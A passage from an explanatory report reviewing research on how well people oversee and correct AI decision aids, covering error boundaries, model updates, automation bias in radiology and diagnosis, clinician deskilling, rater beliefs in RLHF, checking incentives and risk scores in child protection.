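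Workers also improved when Marvin erred on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule, as long as it never erred on others. They hardly improved when it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that did not, and the share making the best choice stayed near half. Accepting Marvin's recommendation was still the right choice for objects outside the rule, because it earned about 1 cent per object on average. But workers who accepted lost 16 cents in 15% of those cases, and they could easily have taken these losses as a reason to stop accepting.

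The game made learning easier than it usually is at work. Workers got feedback after every object and could press a button to get a perfect answer. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers from the analysis.

Language models probably have messier error boundaries than Marvin. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), small changes in phrasing, length or formatting can turn success into failure in ways that are hard to predict. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) proposes that people judge what an AI can do too much by what a human would find easy or hard. A person who sees a model miscount the r's in "strawberry" might conclude that it can't do anything harder, though it may outperform people at tasks they find difficult.

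### When an update moves the errors

Even an accurate mental model becomes outdated when the AI changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may now accept wrong predictions for them.

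Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updating the AI in the assembly-line game by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 objects. Workers earned more if the update only removed errors, for example by narrowing them from blue squares to small blue squares. If it introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right, they earned less than workers who had no update, because they had to relearn when Marvin was wrong.

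In an extreme case, an update can eliminate most of a worker's earnings. A worker who knows the old boundary accepts 80 of every 100 objects and earns $3.20. If Marvin's 15 remaining errors all move into the group the worker trusts, the same behaviour earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. If they all stay within the old boundary, the worker still earns $3.20, and earns $3.40 after learning which extra objects are now safe.

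Such shifts are common in ordinary machine learning. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the first of each pair and 5,000 for the second. The second was always better overall, but it preserved only 40% to 76% of the first's correct answers. Penalizing new errors during training preserved more of those answers, at first with little loss of performance.

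Retraining on an overseer's corrections also updates the system, so it can remove the errors the overseer has learned to watch for and create others where they have stopped checking. Even if the system improves overall, the overseer may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors after each round until they learn where it now fails.

### Noticing that the AI has got worse

An AI can also get worse without an announced update, for instance because of a technical fault. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice. The 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its recommendations to be right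 90% of the time for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The others gave their own answer first and could then revise it, which the researchers expected to make them more likely to reject bad advice.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone. In the others they did better than the AI but worse than the unaided answers of the group that answered first. The AI's yes-or-no advice was always wrong in the last block, so anyone who recognised this could have scored 100% by reversing it.

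Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline afterwards without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help either. Participants who did so scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The answer-first group's unaided accuracy had not fallen significantly, so they must have replaced correct answers with the AI's wrong ones.

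How often participants disagreed with the AI was a clue to its accuracy. Someone who is right 80% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on about 26% of cases when it is 90% accurate, 50% when it is 50% accurate and 80% when it is always wrong. But a disagreement doesn't show who is mistaken, and the experiment never revealed the correct diagnosis. Participants may have blamed themselves. In the group that answered first, participants became less confident in their unaided answers as the AI got worse, although those answers stayed about as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy may have led participants to question their own judgement more than the AI's.

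The trial can't show how often this happens in hospitals. Participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, and the AI became unreliable much faster than most real systems would. The blocks always came in the same order, which may have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra warning sign, so the effect of the wrong advice there can't be separated from that of the mismatch. Still, most participants missed a large drop in the AI's reliability.

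### What experience teaches

Showing overseers the outcomes of their decisions might solve the problem. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, did this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

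| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: judged effectiveness (0–100) | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: judged effectiveness (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. On average, the physicians believed the labels in both experiments, and in the second they also believed that a useless drug worked.

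The physicians' own treatment decisions helped to hide the mistake. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the others. This difference would make the label appear correct, but it would come entirely from treating the "highly sensitive" group more often. A fair test compares treated and untreated patients within each group, but a typical physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

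Vinas and colleagues caution that the task was artificial. Physicians normally know a patient's history, and the participants might have weighed the evidence more carefully if the instructions had described the AI as experimental.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found more encouraging evidence. Most of the original studies gave people little chance to learn, for example because participants never found out whether their decisions were right. Humans and AI together tended to do better in studies that gave this feedback. Studies that combined feedback with explanations of the AI's advice showed gains over the better of the human or the AI alone, while those with explanations but no feedback showed losses. The studies may differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't prove that feedback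 caused the gains.

Whether overseers can tell when the AI is wrong probably depends partly on the kind of feedback they get. In the assembly-line game, one result showed whether Marvin had been right about one object, but in the drug experiments, one recovery gave almost no evidence about the label, since the patient might have recovered anyway. When single outcomes are such weak evidence, overseers need someone to compare many of them systematically, and must sometimes act against the AI's advice to make that comparison possible.

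### Ratings depend on what raters expect of the agent

Raters' beliefs about an AI also affect the feedback that trains it. Suppose raters compare two recordings of a self-driving car, one on a short road along a cliff and the other on a longer road inland. Both trips end safely. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly should prefer the short road, but one who expects it to swerve sometimes should prefer the long one. The experiment with Elfie concerned people's beliefs about the ground, whereas this example concerns their beliefs about how well the car will drive after training.

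In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) model raters as judging each action by what they think the agent will do next. In one example, a safe choice is worth 0 points, and a risky one leads to a second choice that wins or loses 10. A rater who expects the agent to make the second choice well will favour the risky one. But if the trained agent gets the second choice wrong 70% of the time, the risky choice is worth −4 points on average (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10).

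They prove a limit on the damage from one such misjudgement:

value of the trained agent ≥ value of the best agent the training could produce − δ/(1 − γ)

Here δ is the gap between the rater's estimate of an action's value and the ideal estimate, the one that leads to the best agent after training. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, misjudging an action by 1 point can lead to a loss of up to 10 points. The proof assumes that raters compare single actions and make no random mistakes, and that training follows every rating exactly.

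In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often an agent made random moves on a grid with cliffs, and how often the simulated rater expected it to. At three of the four rates tested, the agent scored highest when the rater's expectation was correct. When the agent made no random moves, it scored 7.92 with a rater who expected none and between 1.71 and 3.49 with raters who expected some. The opposite error lowered the score less. When the agent moved randomly half the time, it scored −8.45 with a rater who expected no random moves and −7.36 with one who expected the correct rate.

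They also tested whether real people's beliefs affect their ratings. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched neither. All then compared 15 pairs of videos in which the car drove legally, faster in one and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who had seen neither video. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. The researchers did not train a car on these ratings.

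Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the agent's known limitations and showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. Otherwise, raters may keep giving ratings suited to the agent as it behaved at the start.

### Why rare errors are expensive to catch

Even an overseer who could learn the error boundary needs a reason to look for errors. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that overseers become harder to motivate as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When errors are rare, careful checking almost never changes the result, so a worker paid for results has little reason to do it.

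Suppose a check takes effort worth 20 cents to the worker and catches half the AI's errors, and the employer pays a fixed reward for each correct output. If the AI errs 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of the reward by 5 percentage points, so the reward must be at least $4 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1% it must be at least $40, and at 0.1% at least $400. Most of that money would pay for outputs that were correct before anyone checked them.

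Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the final work, the necessary payment rises without limit as errors become rarer. With a fixed reward per correct output, it grows in proportion to one over the error rate. More elaborate rules might slow this growth.

Their solution is to plant errors. If the employer makes the AI's answer wrong on 5% of tasks and pays $8 for each planted error that the worker corrects, a worker who checks earns an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $8 = 20 cents per task. That is enough to compensate for the effort, no matter how rare the AI's own errors are. But the planted errors must resemble real ones, or workers could learn to spot them and ignore the rest.

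The theory assumes that workers know the error rate and weigh only pay against effort, whereas a radiologist may also check for the patient's sake. Knowledge at Wharton, summarizing the research for managers, warns that professional norms alone will not keep people attentive when the AI rarely fails. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters offers some support. Collins recounts in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve, while those with a weaker AI were more alert and got better at working with it.

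Bastani and Cachon's work suggests a better remedy than making AI worse on purpose, which is to make it predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose one model errs at random on 2% of scans. A radiologist who catches half the errors but changes 2% of correct answers to wrong ones would raise the error rate to about 3% by reviewing every scan, so the hospital does best to accept this model's answers without review. A second model errs on 3% of scans, but all its errors fall within a known tenth of cases, such as images from the old scanner. Out of 10,000 scans, the radiologist reviews only those 1,000, fixes 150 of the 300 errors and adds 14. The final error rate is 1.6%, lower than the first model's 2%, although the second model is less accurate on its own.

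Checking is also worthwhile at a lower reward with the second model, because three in ten of the scans under review contain an error. A 20-cent check breaks even at a reward of about $1.33 per correct output, compared with $20 for the first model.

Developers may be able to get part of this benefit without changing where a model fails, by giving overseers confidence scores that are higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, a 2025 experiment, compared AI advisers that were all 66% accurate. When an adviser's confidence tracked its errors more closely, participants were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided answers.

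## Automation bias and the loss of skill

An overseer may have the evidence and skill to see that an AI is wrong and still accept its answer. The case for human correction depends on people acting on what they know, but experiments with radiologists, physicians and teachers suggest that they often don't, particularly when they have already seen the AI's answer.

### What counts as automation bias

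Automation bias means following an automated suggestion against other available evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the overseer does something wrong because the system suggested it. For example, a radiologist might report a harmless calcification as a bleed because the software marked it. In an error of omission, the overseer fails to act because the system gave no warning. The radiologist might, for instance, pass over a visible bleed because the software didn't mark it.

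Giving the same wrong answer as the AI doesn't necessarily show automation bias. A radiologist who lacks the knowledge to recognise faint bleeds would miss them without the software too. A radiologist at the end of a long shift may skim every scan out of inattention, whatever the software does. Inattention is harder to distinguish from automation bias when people stop looking because the software is there, or because they have approved a hundred of its requests that day. Many errors of omission happen this way.

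The direct test for automation bias is to compare the same people with and without the AI's suggestion, but not every study does this. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation in which residents assessed breast images, counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. That count includes mistakes the residents would have made alone.

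Following the AI can also be justified. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, define automation bias as giving the AI's information too much weight relative to one's own. Suppose a radiologist looks at a shadow on a scan and puts the chance of a bleed at 60%. The software marks 90% of bleeds and wrongly marks 10% of scans without one, and it leaves this scan unmarked. If its errors are unrelated to whatever makes the shadow hard to read, the chance of a bleed is now:

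(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 14%

A radiologist who had to choose an answer should switch to "no bleed", and would be wrong about one time in seven, which is a reasonable mistake. The radiologist would show automation bias by treating the chance of a bleed as 1% and sending the patient home, when the chance is 14% and may well justify another scan.

### Wrong suggestions on breast and brain scans

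In the best-known experiment on radiologists, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

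| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

These differences overstate the harm. The researchers did not compare these results with the radiologists' results without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, so the differences combine the gain from right suggestions with the loss from wrong ones. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 60% correctly on their own, for example, right suggestions added 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away 40. The wrong suggestions were also far more common than in real products, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

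A smaller study of brain scans includes the missing comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers correctly rated 63% as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each group gave only 30 such ratings, so chance may partly explain why the very experienced readers did no worse with AI.

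Errors of omission can be just as large. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the median reader's detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers could find most of these cancers on their own, so lack of knowledge can't explain the drop. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

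### Training, nudges and the order of presentation

In an article by RSNA, a society of radiologists, Dratsch suggested three remedies: showing how probable each AI output is, teaching users how the system reaches its outputs, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who had already had similar training. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult conventional sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had planted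 serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The share of cases in which the physician's top diagnosis was right fell from 90.5% to 76.1%.

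The training evidently did not make the physicians immune to automation bias, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group without AI, and the error-free group can't stand in for one because good advice probably raised its scores. The trial therefore doesn't show whether an AI adviser that is wrong half the time is worse than none.

A trial from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar design to test on-screen warnings. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians saw the advice alone. The others also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The ratings were averages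 from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That gain is about half the size of the harm that Qazi and colleagues measured, though the two trials used different models and physicians. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Besides reminding physicians to be careful, the traffic light gave them a second opinion on the case. The three other models behind it were not especially likely to repeat an error that a researcher had planted. They would be more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT made by itself, since language models' errors overlap, and a green light on a shared mistake could make a physician more confident in it.

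Hospitals can also change when the AI's answer appears. *Nature Medicine* published a study of this by Orson Xu and colleagues in August 2026, summarised in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, and medical students fell in between. But participants who saw the AI's answer before forming their own, including physicians, deferred to it more.

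These results suggest asking overseers to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. That may not be enough, because an early answer helps only if the overseer is willing to keep it. In the heart-sound trial, participants who answered first still gave up correct answers once they saw the AI's wrong ones.

A warning may help people notice errors. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), 93% of participants who were told about the risk of error later said they had noticed mistakes, compared with 82% of those who were not. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. Participants who made more errors by accepting the AI's biased advice also tended to find that advice more helpful, so an overseer's satisfaction with an AI is poor evidence that the oversight works.

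### Too much deference and too little

Some of this deference is not specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, which they believed came from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) found that the source of a proposed grade can matter, depending on the direction of the error. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in one version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the other, where only one was. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and others that an AI had. All of them then entered the grade they thought the student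 deserved.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' grades differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.4 points if they believed a colleague had proposed the harsh grade and 1.6 points if they believed an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased this error by 0.3 points (22%). When the proposed grade was too generous, the average error was 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference small enough to be chance.

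Anyone could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers, so the teachers knew enough to correct the harsh grade. But the AI label had a small effect compared with having any grade to start from. A teacher who left the harsh grade unchanged would have been 3 points off, and nearly half of that error remained even when teachers thought a colleague had given the grade.

The teachers deferred to the AI even though they rated it well below the colleague and were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade students. Goulas and colleagues think that a harsh AI seemed more competent to the teachers. This explanation is uncertain, because the teachers answered the questions about competence after grading and on average still rated the AI as less able than the colleague. The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were younger, more educated or more confident with technology,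 but the differences between groups may be due to chance.

Other experiments have found the opposite error, in which people give good advice too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. In their study of 227 radiologists, described earlier, AI help didn't improve diagnoses on average. It improved them when the AI's predictions were confident and made them worse when the predictions were uncertain. In theory, automation neglect alone can't make good advice harmful, since a person who gives it too little weight still gains something. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to radiologists double counting evidence that the AI had also used. They conclude that hospitals should mostly give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better.

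Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, isolated distrust of AI more directly. They asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to estimate the chance of a urinary tract infection in written cases, before and after a test result. Some physicians read that the result came from an AI, and others that it came from a dipstick, a familiar test with the same stated accuracy. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it. Those who used the AI overlooked that its positive and negative results were not equally informative. Together, these responses led physicians to prescribe more antibiotics with the AI result.

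The same overseer can show both automation bias, which lowers the catch rate, and automation neglect, which raises the wrongful override rate. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people responded too little to an AI's predictions but also made less effort when the AI was confident. A radiologist may likewise overrule the software on a scan they have studied closely, because they trust their own eyes too much, and then miss a bleed on the next scan because the software marked nothing and they hardly looked.

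General advice to trust the AI less might therefore help on the second scan but would do more harm on scans like the first.

### Whether automation takes away the practice

An overseer needs skill to correct an AI, and using the AI may erode that skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about operators of industrial plants and other automated systems in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the machine and step in when it fails. But an operator who no longer does the work every day gets out of practice. Interventions are rare but important, and the monitoring in between is tiring. Bainbridge concluded that automation can increase the amount of training an operator needs.

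If the same is true of AI, human correction would get worse as the system takes over more of the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provided the first direct evidence from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

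In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy. As part of a larger trial, they then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The nineteen doctors who took part had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

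| Period and method | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI prompts become less focused and less motivated without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI.

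If exposure to AI weakens unaided performance, randomised trials may exaggerate AI's benefits. In the last two rows of the table, AI appears to raise detection by about 3 points, yet the same centres did better before they had it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that the claim about trials is hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI before.

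The study's design leaves other explanations open. It did not randomise the "before" and "after" periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. A different mix of patients or a busier schedule could lower detection both with and without AI. The data also don't show how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou considers a serious gap. The largest fall, 12 points, was at the centre with the highest initial rate, as one would expect if that rate had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

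It is also unclear whether a fall within three months, among doctors with an average of 28 years' experience, means that they lost skill. In a published letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, an immediate failure of judgement, from what they call skill reallocation, in which a doctor who can rely on a tool for one part of a task practises that part less and pays more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In their view, this is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods of work without it. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result.

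Later evidence has mostly been more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres. Among inexperienced doctors, this share was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment, the inexperienced doctors did no better or worse once AI was removed than they had before it was introduced.

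Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so that result rests mainly on the other four. The measure also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, and Sánchez reports that small growths accounted for much of the benefit of AI in an earlier randomised trial. The study could therefore have missed a loss of skill at finding the smallest polyps.

An editorial on a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), reports no decline in unaided detection over three years of AI use, and some improvement among doctors who were already good at it. The study covered one centre, and its team included developers of the AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study of six doctors, found that those trained with AI later did better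 than those trained without it.

None of these studies fully tests Bainbridge's argument, because the doctors never stopped practising. They still steered the instrument and looked at the bowel wall in every examination, and the doctors in the Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues did nearly half of their later examinations without AI. If Bainbridge is right, the loss of skill should be greatest where the system does the whole task and the person only approves the result.

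### How biased readings can add up to better screening

If wrong suggestions mislead even experienced radiologists, one might expect AI to make breast screening worse. A large randomised trial in Sweden found the opposite. It assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software scored each mammogram for risk, and in most cases only one radiologist then read it, while those with the highest scores went to two. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. Sánchez gives these figures from the trial's reports:

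| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

The third row follows from the first two, since 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) is about 80.5%. Most of the improvement in that row comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women found at screening. The number diagnosed between screenings fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, which could be chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing and would have been diagnosed later or never caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so how much the women benefited is still unknown.

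Even so, the AI group found more cancers with no more false alarms and far less work. This is compatible with strong automation bias, because the bias experiments measure how people do when the AI is wrong, whereas the trial measures how they do across all cases. If a is the share of cancers that the AI marks, then:

change in share of cancers found = a × (gain on marked cancers) − (1 − a) × (loss on unmarked cancers)

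Suppose that a radiologist finds 75% of the cancers the AI would mark when working without it, and 90% when it marks them. For cancers the AI misses, take the figures from the eye-tracking study, 71% without AI and 39% with it. For 100 cancers, the results are:

| | AI marks 90 of 100 | AI marks 60 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Found without AI | 67.5 + 7.1 = 74.6 | 45 + 28.4 = 73.4 |
| Found with AI | 81 + 3.9 = 84.9 | 54 + 15.6 = 69.6 |

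The radiologist is equally biased in both columns. With the better AI, the radiologist finds 13.5 more cancers because of the marks and misses 3.2 because of the bias, so screening improves. With the weaker AI, the bias causes the radiologist to miss more cancers than the marks help find. The two effects are equal when the AI marks about 68% of cancers.

The high rate of wrong suggestions in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues matters for the same reason. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced readers rated about 62% of mammograms correctly overall. If only 2% had been wrong and the readers had been just as easily misled, they would have rated about 78% correctly.

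In the example, the whole gain comes from the software pointing out cancers that the radiologist would have missed. The radiologist becomes worse at correcting the software, catching 39% of the cancers it misses instead of 71%. The Swedish trial therefore supports using AI in screening, but it is not evidence that radiologists reliably correct the AI. Its published results compare two ways of organising the work, which differed in how many radiologists read each mammogram as well as in whether they had help from AI.

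Sánchez suggests that AI helps most where people can check its output with little effort. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis for a complicated case takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. In a trial with 50 physicians and six such cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not examine why the physicians gained so little, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

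An overall gain can also hide losses for some patients. If the software marks 90% of cancers in most women but only 60% in women with a certain type of breast tissue, the same radiologist would find more cancers in the first group than without the software, and fewer in the second. A screening programme that tracked only its total detection rate would record an improvement.

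## Human discretion over risk scores in child protection and courts

A risk score is a number that a statistical model computes from a person's records, such as the chance that a child will end up in foster care or that a defendant will miss a court date. Social workers and judges see the score but make the final decision and may disregard it. Unlike breast-screening programmes, which can eventually compare radiologists' reports with the cancers that turned up, they often can't check their judgements against outcomes. Studies of how they use this discretion in daily work have found encouraging results in child protection and mostly discouraging ones in courts.

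### Why good overrides are hard to recognise

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant until trial, but the judge overrides it and jails him. He can't miss his court date while in jail, so nobody learns whether the override prevented anything. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls this the selective label problem. Researchers can't safely assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because the judge may have jailed him for something the record doesn't contain.

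Economists can estimate how likely some jailed defendants were to miss court if released, because some courts assign cases to judges at random. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge are each randomly assigned 100 cases. The strict judge releases 60 people, of whom 6 miss court, and the lenient judge releases 80, of whom 14 do. The two sets of 100 defendants should be alike, so if the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the 20 extra people account for the 8 extra missed court dates. That suggests a 40% risk among people whom the strict judge would jail and the lenient judge would release. Researchers still have to make assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

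The other difficulty is that a decision may serve aims the algorithm does not include, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem. A judge who gives a low-risk offender a long sentence may have misjudged the risk, or may have judged it correctly and wanted to punish a serious crime. Bail is easier to study than sentencing because some places allow judges to consider only whether a defendant will flee or be rearrested.

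A child protection agency seldom learns what happened in a family it chose not to visit. And if a visit prevents the harm that a score predicted, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. The best evidence gets around these difficulties and comes from two sources, a technical fault that displayed wrong scores and a randomised trial that used hospital records.

### When the displayed score was wrong

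Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates each child's chance of being placed outside the home and of being reported again. It shows the highest score for any child in the report, on a scale from 1 to 20. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool flags the report as a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

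The county later discovered that some displayed scores were wrong because database queries had sometimes returned zeros in place of real information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Workers did not blindly follow the display, since they investigated reports with the same displayed score at different rates depending on the correct score. Among reports displayed as 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. They also investigated 66% of all cases that showed the mandatory flag, but 57% of those that showed it by mistake.

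Workers could do this because they had other evidence. They heard the allegation, which the tool did not use, and they could open the county's records, which still showed the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score, would do as well.

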